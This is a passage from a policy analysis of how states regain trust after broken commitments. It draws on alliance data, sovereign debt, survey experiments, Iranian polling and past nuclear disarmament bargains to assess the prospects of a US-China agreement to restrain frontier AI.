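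It is unclear whether a record of broken alliances attaches to the state or to its current leader. When LeVeck and Narang added a measure of outside threats and controlled for the time since the last violation, the state's score no longer had a clear effect. The current leader's score did have a clear effect, but in a model that did not control for elapsed time. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, nevertheless prefer to judge states, since alliances usually outlast the leaders who sign them and many democratic leaders leave office before they have much of a record. These results give a rival no firm basis for deciding whether to judge a new American president by the country's past violations.

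### Different terms and different company

States that ally with past violators may protect themselves through the treaty's terms. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, tested this on two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001. She looked for three burdensome provisions: precise wording about when the obligations apply, links to other issues, and joint institutions. States were more willing to include these provisions when a prospective member had a history of violations, but mainly in alliances between states of similar strength.

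The pattern was weaker between unequal states. Mattes argues that this is because the strong partner sees no need for such provisions, while the weak one wants them but cannot insist. This suggests that China and the United States could each demand a tightly written AI treaty from the other, but a smaller country, which has more to fear from betrayal, would be less able to insist on one.

Narang and LeVeck found that partners also spread the risk of a broken commitment. They examined 602 occasions on which a state joined an offensive or defensive alliance. For each violation in its past, the state was about 4 percent more likely to enter an alliance of three or more members than one with a single partner. In a larger alliance, the others can still fight if one member does not. Members of these larger alliances also tended to have less closely related histories of violation, so they were less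 likely to all default at once.

Unreliable members usually brought more military strength, which helps explain why other states accepted them. States with unreliable partners also held more alliances as insurance. For each additional violation by its least reliable ally, a state held about 5 percent more two-member alliances. Narang and LeVeck warn that this result could partly reflect arithmetic, because a state with many allies is more likely to have an unreliable one.

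All these effects are modest. The model of which states join larger alliances explained 30 to 35 percent of the variation, and adding a state's record of violations contributed only one percentage point of that. Region, power and the number of existing alliances explained much more.

### Borrowing after a default

Government debt is a useful comparison because a foreign lender, like a treaty partner, can seldom force a state to keep its word. It also allows researchers to see distrust as a price. In the standard model that Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, set out, a lender will pay

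q = (1 − π)/(1 + r)

today for a promise of 1 next year, where π is the chance of default and r is the return on a safe loan. If r is 3 percent and the lender sees a 5 percent chance of default, the borrower pays 8.4 percent interest. If a bad record raises that chance to 15 percent, the rate rises to about 21 percent. The lender can still do business with the borrower, at least until it can no longer afford the interest.

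A state that defaults also loses access to credit for some time. In the model, it has some chance each year of returning to the market with its old debts forgiven. Most of the studies that Tomz and Wright cite show that investors charge returning defaulters more than countries with clean records. This premium is easy to underestimate, because a country that defaulted may also have high debt or slow growth, for which investors would charge it more anyway. A 2015 article in the IMF's magazine, which accounts for such differences and uses a more detailed score of credit history, finds a larger and longer-lasting premium than earlier research did.

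In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of lending, Michael Tomz explains how a borrower's reputation changes. Investors are wary of first-time borrowers and relax as a country builds up a history of payment. After that, they revise their opinion mainly when the country surprises them. They think less of a country that defaults in good times and more of one that pays through a depression when they expected it to default. This closely matches what LeVeck and Narang found for alliances. A state with a bad record therefore repairs it fastest by keeping a promise when it has an obvious excuse not to.

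Lenders seem to have secured repayment without much force. Gersovitz's *A Review of Michael Tomz's Reputation and International Cooperation* (2009) summarises the historical argument that debtors complied because they wanted future loans, and that military or trade sanctions did little to sustain lending. This is the most encouraging result for anyone designing an AI agreement, since no outside power could force the United States or China to comply.

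### How far this carries over to AI

Unreliable states continue to get alliances and loans, but often on stricter terms, at a higher price or in larger groups. One reason, which clearly applies to AI, is that states put up with unreliable allies that were strong. A pause on frontier AI would be useless without the United States and China, so other governments will have to deal with both, whatever they think of their records.

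Lenders' protections are harder to apply to AI agreements. A bank can lend to forty countries, lose its money in one and cover the loss with interest from the rest. A government that fears a decisive strategic advantage has only one rival that matters and may be unable to recover from a betrayal, so no compensation would make up for the risk. Stricter inspection and smaller first steps are rough equivalents of higher interest, but they help only if they reduce the damage from betrayal.

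Adding members also does less to reduce the risk in an AI pause than in a defensive alliance. If one of ten allies deserts, the other nine can still fight, but nine faithful members of a pause achieve little if the tenth is a leading developer and races ahead. Extra members would be useful if they controlled the supply of chips or helped to punish a breach, but their good records would not offset a leader's bad one. Of the findings about alliances, Mattes's is the most relevant to a Chinese-American agreement, because it concerns what two equals write into a treaty when they distrust each other.

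Alliance records show whether a state fights for its friends, but a restraint agreement depends on whether it refrains from exploiting a rival. A reliable ally can still frighten its enemies. Crescenzi separates the two kinds of behavior in a later book, where reputations for conflict make crises worse and reputations for reliability make cooperation more likely. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* adds that when a state breaks a security commitment, others may arm, form alliances against it and refuse informal cooperation. Counts of new alliances miss these responses. They also mostly show whether a violator found any partner at all, whereas an AI deal may require it to regain the trust of the state it cheated.

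States choose their partners, and this distorts the results in ways that no one has fully corrected. Researchers can observe the terms of treaties that states signed, but not the terms that states would have needed in deals they considered hopeless. If the most distrusted states never negotiated, the treaties that exist make distrust look easier to manage than it is. A clean record may also belong either to a state that kept hard promises or to one that was never tested. Narang and LeVeck acknowledge this and try to account for it by controlling for how active and powerful each state was.

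Narang and LeVeck rely on a list of only 71 violations of two-member alliances between 1919 and 1989, and compiling it required judgement. The compilers first looked for an obvious violation of the terms. If they found none, they blamed a state that had declared the alliance over on its own or broken off relations, and failing that, they followed the judgement of most experts. The list therefore does not distinguish open exit from outright cheating. It leaves out violations of larger alliances because responsibility is hard to assign, a problem that an AI treaty with many members would share. It stops in 1989 because states have ended almost no alliances since.

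The single American entry, in 1980, shows how much the count depends on these rules. It is almost certainly the defence treaty with Taiwan, which President Carter ended after recognising the government in Beijing. He gave a year's notice, as the treaty allowed. Taiwan had good reason to feel abandoned, but China had demanded that the United States end the treaty. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States therefore has one disputed breach in the best-known dataset on broken alliances, and China has none. No dataset yet covers agreements to limit AI.

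## What experiments and polls show about trust after a breach

Treaty records cannot isolate the effect of a broken promise, because states that break promises also differ from others in power, region and the dangers they face. Survey experiments avoid this problem. Researchers write a short crisis scenario, called a *vignette*, and randomly vary one detail, such as whether a country kept its last deal. They then compare the answers of people who read different versions. The respondents are usually ordinary Americans, who lose nothing if they misjudge the other side.

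### Whether a record of restraint makes a promise believable

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes a March 2018 survey that asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens to pressure American forces nearby if Washington refuses. Some respondents read that China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam over another group of islands, while others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

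Respondents then judged whether China would leave American forces alone if the United States gave way. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not", their average confidence was 1.72 if China had pressed Vietnam and 2.06 if it had kept the deal. A good record moved people only from mild distrust to thinking the odds were roughly even. It also made them about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. Respondents did not take China's restraint as a sign of weakness, since they found its threat no less believable when it had kept the deal.

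The vignette also varied which country was stronger in the region. Chinese superiority lowered confidence in China's promise by about 0.2 points, while the kept deal raised it by about 0.35, more than offsetting the loss. But regional superiority is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. Cebul and colleagues note that a good record can settle doubts about what a state wants, but eases a commitment problem only if the state values its reputation highly enough.

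In the experiment's version with the bad record, China had bullied a neighbour as well as gone back on a deal, so respondents may have reacted to the bullying rather than the broken deal. Another experiment, in May 2024, separated the two. 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and some also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. The build-up was the same in both versions, so only the broken promise could explain a difference in responses.

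For China, the share of respondents who said they would believe its future commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan it fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two drops was too large to attribute to chance. This fits Mercer's argument about blaming a rival's character, but a simpler explanation is that Japan is an American ally, and Americans may not mind a broken promise that leaves an ally better armed. Under either explanation, the United States and China should expect to lose more trust with each other than with their friends when they break agreements.

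The distrust was also fairly narrow. Respondents who learned of the broken commitment were not clearly less willing to work with the Chinese or Japanese government, so people can apparently doubt a government's word and still be willing to work with it.

How far these findings apply to negotiators is uncertain. Cebul and colleagues argue that leaders think further ahead than most citizens, and so should care more about whether a promise will last. The respondents who most resembled policymakers answered much like the rest. But officials also have intelligence reports and interests of their own, and Press found that leaders in past crises paid little attention to their opponents' records. A vignette also states the record in a sentence or two that respondents can hardly miss, while an official has to pick it out from hundreds of other facts. The experiments are therefore better evidence that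 a record matters than of how much it matters.

### Whether the record belongs to the leader or the country

Alliance data did not clearly show whether a rival should judge a new president by the country's past. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) tested the question directly in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, but they studied reputations for standing firm in crises rather than for keeping promises.

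In one study, 1,804 Americans recruited online read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. Country A had either stood firm or backed down in the last two crises, under its current leader or the previous one. The leader had either "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. Respondents put the chance that A would stand firm at an average of 80 percent if it had done so in the past, and 35 percent if it had backed down. In a second study by the same researchers, 3,177 people read a detailed story about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. A record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that Iran would do so again from 32 to 66 percent. The smaller effect may mean that a country's record matters less when people have more information.

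The table shows how many percentage points a firm record added to these estimates under the same leader and under a new one. The figures are calculated from the regression results of Renshon and colleagues.

| Story | Leader's control | Same leader | New leader | Share of the effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries A and B | Very little | 55 | 39 | 70% |
| Countries A and B | Complete | 52 | 28 | 54% |
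| United States and Iran | Very little | 36 | 31 | 87% |
| United States and Iran | Complete | 39 | 29 | 74% |

Most of the reputation stayed with the country, even when the leader controlled everything. The earlier calculation gave the country's record half the weight, and a new leader raised a rival's trust from 28 to 49 percent. With a weight of 74 percent, as in the Iranian story with a powerful leader, trust would rise only to about 39 percent. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a book chapter based on a different survey experiment, supports this. The state's reputation and its interest in the dispute were the only two background factors that consistently affected how people judged a new leader's resolve.

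Renshon and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people attach a reputation to whoever makes the decisions. They expect observers to judge democratic leaders more individually on national security, where leaders have more discretion, than on monetary policy. By this reasoning, China would have good reason to study the president if a president could withdraw from an AI agreement without Congress, but would learn more from the country's record if withdrawal required congressional approval.

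### Whether voters punish a leader who breaks a promise

In political science, an *audience cost* is the support a leader loses by going back on a public threat or promise. Most experiments on audience costs test threats. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) also tested promises to stay out of a conflict and found that Americans disapproved of a president who broke one. A later attempt to repeat this result failed, so the penalty may depend on the circumstances or the period.

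*Reneging on alliances* (Xu, Quek and Souva 2023) found that voters were more forgiving of a broken alliance commitment when keeping it would have been costly. Leaders gained nothing from various ways of sidestepping the commitment, although the same tactics help a leader who backs down from a public threat. If voters treat an AI agreement like an alliance, their forgiveness of costly commitments would make the agreement less credible. A cap on AI would look most costly when a rival seemed about to pull ahead, so voters would punish a president least for breaking it when the temptation to do so was strongest.

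Politicians can also change what voters think the country owes. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization (2023)* concludes from experiments about the alliance with South Korea that polarising messages can reduce public support for allies. In two other experiments, Americans became less willing to send troops when the president and opposition leaders agreed that an alliance did not legally require it. That legal argument persuaded them more than an appeal to the national interest. Sidestepping failed in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but voters could well reject a president's own excuse and still accept a reading of the treaty that both parties endorse. Vague wording gives politicians more room to offer such a reading, which is a reason to define the obligations in an AI agreement precisely.

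Domestic punishment can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* describes an experiment in which 1,404 Americans correctly recognised that a foreign leader would face punishment at home for backing down from a threat. Whether people recognise a similar punishment for breaking a promise of restraint is a separate question, and Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a breach that seemed beneficial.

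### Iranian opinion before and after the US exit

Iran is a rare case in which pollsters asked the public about a deal both before and after another party abandoned it. The University of Maryland and IranPoll, a polling company based in Toronto, surveyed Iranians repeatedly on the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in May 2018. Smeltz, Farmanesh and Helm (2021), in *Iranians and Americans Support A Mutual Return to JCPOA*, published the series, which includes these results:

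| Date | Approve of the deal | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 76% | 21% |
| March 2016 | 72% | 21% |
| June 2017 | 67% | 28% |
| January 2018 | 55% | 34% |
| December 2018 | 51% | 39% |
| October 2019 | 42% | 52% |
| October 2020 | 44% | 48% |
| February 2021 | 51% | 41% |

An earlier report, Smeltz and Farmanesh's *Majority of Iranians Oppose Development of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), dates the 42 percent low to December 2019 instead of October.

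Iranians' approval of the nuclear deal fell by 21 points before the United States left it and by 13 points afterwards. Good Authority's *Would Iranians welcome a new nuclear deal?* (2019) attributes part of the early decline to many Iranians having expected all sanctions to end, which was more than the deal provided. By January 2018, six in ten said that the United States had not lifted all the sanctions it had agreed to lift, nearly twice as many as in 2016. A government can therefore lose the trust of the other country's public before it formally leaves a deal, and partly over things it never promised. Governments that oversold the benefits of an AI pause would run the same risk.

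Iranians' views on the lesson of the deal are a closer measure of trust in the other side than their approval of it. According to Good Authority, 67 percent of Iranians said in January 2018 that concessions had not been worthwhile, because Iran could not be confident that other world powers would honour their side. The share was 72 percent in December 2018, after the American exit, so most of the distrust predated the exit. The rise is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce. The question is also an imperfect measure of trust in the United States, because it combined a judgement about concessions with a reason for it and referred to world powers in general.

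Iranians' confidence in the United States fell from 45 percent in 2015 to 12 percent in 2018. The share who expected European countries, which had stayed in the nuclear deal, to meet their obligations also fell, from 61 percent in June 2018 to 44 percent in December. The Europeans were struggling to maintain trade with Iran under American sanctions, and Iran's leaders were accusing them of failing to deliver. If one major power left an AI agreement, the remaining members might similarly lose trust in each other because they could no longer provide what they had promised together.

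By December 2019, 75 percent of Iranians supported their government's decision to exceed some of the nuclear deal's limits, though the poll question described this as retaliation for the American withdrawal. Despite their distrust, most Iranians still supported returning to the limits if the United States began to meet its obligations. The figure was 69 percent in February 2021, after Joe Biden had promised to rejoin the deal.

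Still, 60 percent of them thought the United States was unlikely to meet its obligations even if it returned. Seventy percent gave Donald Trump's policies the most hostile rating possible, while only 29 percent gave it to Biden's. But a friendlier president had not made the country's promise believable for most of them, which is consistent with the experiments by Renshon and colleagues.

The distrust showed most clearly in the order of steps that Iranians would accept. Some 88 percent agreed with a plan in which Iran would comply after the United States had fully returned to compliance, and 55 percent with one in which both would comply at the same time. Only 32 percent would have let Iran go first. On other disputes, 54 percent were open to talks only after the United States had complied for a few years. A public that feels cheated may accept a new deal but insist that the other side go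 first. That would be difficult to arrange between the United States and China, since each believes the other has broken promises and may therefore refuse to go first.

Polls under authoritarian rule need some caution. IranPoll interviewed people by landline, and a person who fears the state may give a stranger the official view. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said publicly that he did not trust the European signatories, and state media could influence what people believed about who had kept the deal. But most respondents blamed the country's economic problems on mismanagement by their own leaders, so they were not simply repeating the official line. A more serious limit is that the Iranian public did not decide whether to return to the deal. The series above also ends four years before Israel and the United States bombed Iran during negotiations, so the 69 percent is a poor guide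 to what Iranians would accept now.

### Public opinion on AI agreements

Polls on AI mostly ask Americans whether they would accept slower progress if it meant falling behind China. In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if that happened, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Respondents were more divided in a September 2026 Politico poll, summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Sixty-three percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to value staying ahead.

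These questions are about the United States slowing down alone. A restraint agreement would require China to slow down as well, so people who oppose slowing down alone might well support an agreement if they believed China would comply. The polls don't measure that belief, though doubt about compliance is what makes an agreement difficult. Mentioning China does seem to affect the answers. An undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found that 66 percent of Americans wanted policies to limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties, but the prospect of China leading in AI weakened that support.

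Americans have little trust in China. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey covering nine countries, American respondents rated their trust in China at 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they gave an average of 5.09 on the same scale to statements about the value of international rules and the ability of the international order to manage crises. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, American respondents similarly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance in AI and thought American dominance very important, yet preferred multinational and public-private partnerships for managing advanced systems. These results give some reason to think Americans would more readily accept an agreement run by an international body than one that relied on China's word.

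Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found that people who support international cooperation and see AI as beneficial place more trust in many of the actors involved, including rivals. This is a correlation, so it does not show that persuading people of the benefits of cooperation would make them trust China. They might support cooperation because they were already more trusting. Two American experiments, with 39 and 40 participants, tried to increase support for cooperation on AI. One led people to ask whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent system, and the other had them imagine deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither had a clear effect, but support was already high, and samples that small could detect only a very large change.

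Republican opinion could be especially important because an agreement would need support from both parties. When Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced its poll of Republican voters, it claimed that these voters want Trump to negotiate with China on AI (Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*). But a voter can want talks and still oppose any deal that depends on China's compliance.

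In a better test, researchers would tell some respondents that China had kept an earlier agreement and others that it had broken one, then ask about a new agreement to cap AI, varying whether inspectors could check it. No published survey appears to have done this. The same test in China, with the United States as the partner, would be just as useful, but in both countries the officials whose answers matter most are unlikely to take part.

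## Nuclear bargains with weaker states: Libya, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran

Officials rarely take part in survey experiments, but some have faced the same choice in office and publicly explained their decision. In four well-known cases, a weaker state agreed to limit or give up a nuclear capability in return for promises from stronger states. All four bargains broke down, and many commentators conclude that disarming invites attack. A government that sees AI as part of its defences would have the same worry about an AI agreement.

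| State and year | What it gave up | What others promised it | Form of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory | Respect for its borders, no use of force, and consultations if problems arose | Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, frozen at first and later to be dismantled | Two power reactors, fuel oil, better relations and an assurance against American nuclear attack | Political agreement with the United States |
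| Libya, 2003 | An early-stage nuclear programme and its chemical weapons | An end to isolation and, by implication, safety from attack | Private understandings and public statements |
| Iran, 2015 | Two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium | Relief from sanctions over its nuclear programme | Political agreement with six powers, endorsed by the UN Security Council |

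None of these was a treaty that the US Senate had approved.

### Why strong states struggle to reassure weak ones

A strong state that threatens a weak one must convince it that defiance will bring punishment and compliance will not. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that leaders work hard on the threat but neglect the promise to hold back if the weak state complies. He describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which steps that make the threat more convincing, such as moving bombers within range, make the promise less convincing.

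Suppose a state values its weapons programme at 30 and would lose 100 in an attack. It puts the chance of attack at 60 percent if it keeps the programme and 20 percent if it gives the programme up. Refusing has an expected loss of 60. Complying has an expected loss of 50, made up of 30 for the programme and 20 for the remaining risk of attack, so the state complies. Now suppose its enemy sends more forces to the region to make it comply sooner, and the state raises its estimates to 90 percent if it refuses and 65 percent if it complies. The expected loss is now 90 from refusing and 95 from complying, so the larger threat makes the state refuse.

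The state may also expect an attack to do more damage once it has disarmed. At the original odds, it would refuse if it expected that damage to be 170 instead of 100.

American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, according to counts that Pauly cites. Those figures probably understate how well threats work, since a state that expects to give in may do so before anyone threatens it openly. But they are low for the world's strongest country, and Pauly thinks its strength is part of the reason. He also found that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

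A weak state can have good reason to doubt that complying will spare it punishment, even when the strong state is sincere. The same punishment may be tied to several demands, so meeting one may not end it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to Pauly's book, gives the example of South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s. The country refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. A legislature or an ally may also carry out the punishment even if the leaders who made the deal want to honor it.

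A state may also fear that a confession will give its enemies new grounds to punish it. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that in the 1990s Iraq tried never to reveal more than it thought its enemies already knew. Saddam stopped making concessions once he decided that compliance would never lift the sanctions. The recordings are better evidence than most of what leaders say about disarmament, because he was talking to his own advisers.

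### Ukraine

Ukraine inherited its warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. In December 1994 it joined the NPT and signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its existing borders and not to use force against it. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three powers would ask the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, to help. For lesser dangers they promised only to consult. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in English because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine.

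Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. President Putin argued in 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. The memorandum's text contradicts Lavrov, and Putin's argument would let any state abandon its promises to a neighbour whenever that neighbour's government changed.

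In March 2014, the United States and Britain called for the consultations promised in 1994, but Russia stayed away. The two countries also imposed sanctions on Russia and sent weapons to Ukraine, which was more than they had promised. Many Ukrainians still felt that all three countries had failed them. Days before the 2022 invasion, President Zelensky said that Ukraine had received no security in exchange for its arsenal, and that everything agreed in 1994 would be in doubt if new consultations failed.

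It is less clear that Ukraine could have kept the weapons. Russia controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine lacked the facilities to maintain the warheads for long. Perkovich (2026), in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, thinks Ukraine had no choice, and that Russia might well have attacked to take the weapons if Ukraine had tried to keep them. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) acknowledges the practical obstacles but says a full-scale invasion would have been unlikely if Ukraine had been nuclear-armed. Both can be right, because a working arsenal might have deterred Russia in 2022, but Ukraine would first have had to hold on to the weapons through the 1990s.

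### North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactors and reprocessing plant that could supply plutonium for bombs, and let inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States was to arrange for two reactors less suited to weapons work to be built, with a target date of 2003. Until they were running, it would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

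Republicans, many of whom disliked the agreement, won control of Congress a few weeks later. Oil shipments often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. After American officials confronted it in October 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

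Each government could claim that the other had broken the deal first. North Korea pointed to the delays and to President Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil", while the United States pointed to the enrichment work. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but in the same agreement North Korea had promised to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. The enrichment work therefore looks like secret cheating, though the plutonium freeze held for eight years.

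### Libya

Libya's bargain was the least formal of the four. The American invasion of Iraq had made Muammar Qaddafi more willing to negotiate, but he suspected that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway. Pauly describes how the two governments spent months easing that fear. They kept officials who might wreck the deal out of the talks, and privately showed the Libyans what they already knew about the programme, so that Qaddafi had less to lose by confessing.

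Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, and over the next few years the United States lifted sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In 2011 an uprising began, Qaddafi threatened the rebels, and the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's bombing helped the rebels win, and they killed Qaddafi that October.

Pauly counts this as a broken assurance. Defenders of the intervention can reply that nobody had promised to let Qaddafi treat his own citizens as he liked, and that the bombing had nothing to do with his old weapons programme. That is a reasonable legal answer, but it will not reassure a ruler who gives up a weapon to save his regime.

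North Korea has repeatedly cited Libya. In May 2018 John Bolton, then US national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model" for North Korea. State media replied that the United States had coaxed Libya to "disarm itself and then swallowed it up by force". The ruling party's newspaper told its domestic readers that compromise with imperialists was "essentially a death sentence".

These statements are weak evidence of why North Korea built its weapons, because it had tested two before NATO bombed Libya. It also had an incentive in 2018 to demand more in return for giving them up, weeks before its leader, Kim Jong-un, met President Trump. Libya's fate may have strengthened North Korea's determination to keep its weapons, but it cannot explain the decision to build them.

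Libya's fate did not make later deals impossible either. As Pauly points out, Iran signed one with the United States four years after Qaddafi's death.

### How the 2015 deal with Iran became possible

The dispute with Iran was mainly about *enrichment*, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 to a few percent for power reactors or about 90 percent for bombs. From 2003 to 2005 Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, but the United States, which Iran feared most, stayed out. A deal with the Europeans would not have restrained the United States, and Iran resumed enrichment. The United States joined a new offer in 2006, but its secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said "security assurances are not on the table". In 2009, when Iran could still bear the sanctions, President Obama tried conciliation with a new year's greeting and private letters, but this also failed.

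Between 2012 and 2015, Iran faced much stronger threats and received more believable assurances. Its crude oil exports halved from 2011 to 2013, its economy shrank by 9 percent from 2012 to 2014, and the United States showed that it could bomb a buried enrichment plant at Fordow. In secret talks hosted by Oman, American negotiators kept the nuclear issue separate from disputes over missiles and terrorism, so that Iran could expect some relief from a nuclear deal alone. Congress passed a law limiting its own review of sanctions relief, and Israel decided against bombing for the time being.

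The sequence fits Pauly's argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the United States asked for less. In August 2013 it offered to consider limited enrichment on Iranian soil. Pauly replies that everyone could already see this concession coming by 2006, and it was not enough then. But an outline without details is worth less than a firm offer, so the smaller demand probably explains part of the outcome.

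Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, accepted the deal without trusting the other side. He warned his officials in April 2015 that once the Americans had what they wanted, "they will laugh at you". It helped that Iran kept some enrichment under inspection. Perkovich describes this enrichment as Iran's leverage against anyone who broke the deal, and Spaniel's model of nuclear bargains relies on the same kind of leverage.

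When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. The Trump administration argued that more pressure would produce a better agreement. Instead, according to Daryl Kimball (2026) in *Trump's $100 Billion Iran War Mistake*, the exit allowed Iran to rebuild its programme and severely restrict inspectors' access. Iran now has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* (Dumbacher) estimates would be enough for roughly twelve weapons after further enrichment.

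The United States also had reason for distrust. Iran had hidden its early enrichment work in violation of its inspection agreement, had run a weapons programme until 2003, and had concealed Fordow until 2009. But all of this preceded the 2015 deal, which existed because neither side trusted the other. Iran's past cheating was a much better reason to demand strict inspection than to leave a deal that provided it.

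### Two attacks during negotiations

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran while American and Iranian negotiators were between rounds of talks, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Three months earlier, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, although Israel thought the danger was urgent. The talks lacked two of the conditions that had helped in 2015: Israel could attack on its own and no longer held back, and many in Washington wanted a deal that also covered missiles and Iran's regional allies.

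Horschig (2025), in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy*, argued that the damage was smaller than critics feared. The American operation lasted 18 hours and hit only nuclear sites, many governments tolerated it, and a ceasefire followed within days. The operation may even have discouraged other states from seeking weapons. Her argument was reasonable in October 2025, but it depended on the strikes being brief and limited.

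On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei and many other senior officials. In Brown University's interview *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), Pauly said the war looked like an attempt to change Iran's government. If so, no nuclear concession could have prevented it.

Iran and the United States were negotiating again before the attack. Das reports in *War on Iran during nuclear negotiations undermines the US’s ability to talk* that the Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, announced the day before the attack that Iran had agreed to give up its enriched uranium and accept full inspection. Das adds "if true", since a mediator has an interest in making a deal sound close. Iran might also have offered more than it would have delivered. The attack made it impossible to find out, and Iranian officials later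 told mediators that they did not want to be "fooled again".

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

After an April ceasefire, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026. In its first clause, published in Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026), they and their allies "undertake from now on not to initiate any war". Iran had received no such written promise in 2015. The United States would lift its naval blockade, Iran would help ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, and the two would negotiate a final deal within 60 days. A binding Security Council resolution would endorse that deal, according to The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026).

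The promise lasted less than three weeks. American forces resumed strikes on 7 July, in response to Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and Trump declared the ceasefire "over" the next day. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum first.

The memorandum's wording made that dispute more likely. It required Iran only to use its "best efforts" to keep shipping safe, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). An American official had described the memorandum as a dial, with better Iranian behaviour bringing more economic relief. Gradual exchange is often a good approach for states that distrust each other, and Powell's model supports it, but both sides must agree on whether each step has taken place. Iran and the United States fell out over shipping before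 they could settle the nuclear questions, which the memorandum had left for later.

The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal. On 9 November, CNN's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported talks behind the scenes. Three days later, Trump said that the United States did not need an agreement and told Vice President JD Vance, who had just proposed direct talks, to concentrate on domestic matters. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) also quotes Trump's 4 November defence of the war, in which he said he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer". Such a threat may frighten Iran, but it also suggests that compliance would not keep the country safe.

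As of 7 December the talks were stalled, the American blockade continued and the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes. The day before, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said that "there is no trust", according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). He did not rule out negotiations, but complained that "it was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table". Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports him as saying that the United States could earn Iran's trust either by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking confidence-building steps that would let the two sides discuss them. Most Iranians in the 2021 poll had also wanted the United States to go first.

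Iran is still open to a deal with the United States, even though the United States left one agreement and has twice attacked Iran during negotiations.

### Do states that disarm get attacked?

Chatham House sets out the popular argument against giving up nuclear weapons: Iraq and Libya gave up their programmes and came under attack, Ukraine gave up its arsenal and Russia invaded, and North Korea built nuclear weapons and has so far avoided attack.

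The bargains with Libya, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran are famous because they ended badly. Several other states gave up nuclear weapons or programmes and have not been invaded by a foreign power since. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons around 1990, Kazakhstan and Belarus returned Soviet warheads to Russia, and Argentina, Brazil, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan dropped programmes or serious plans.

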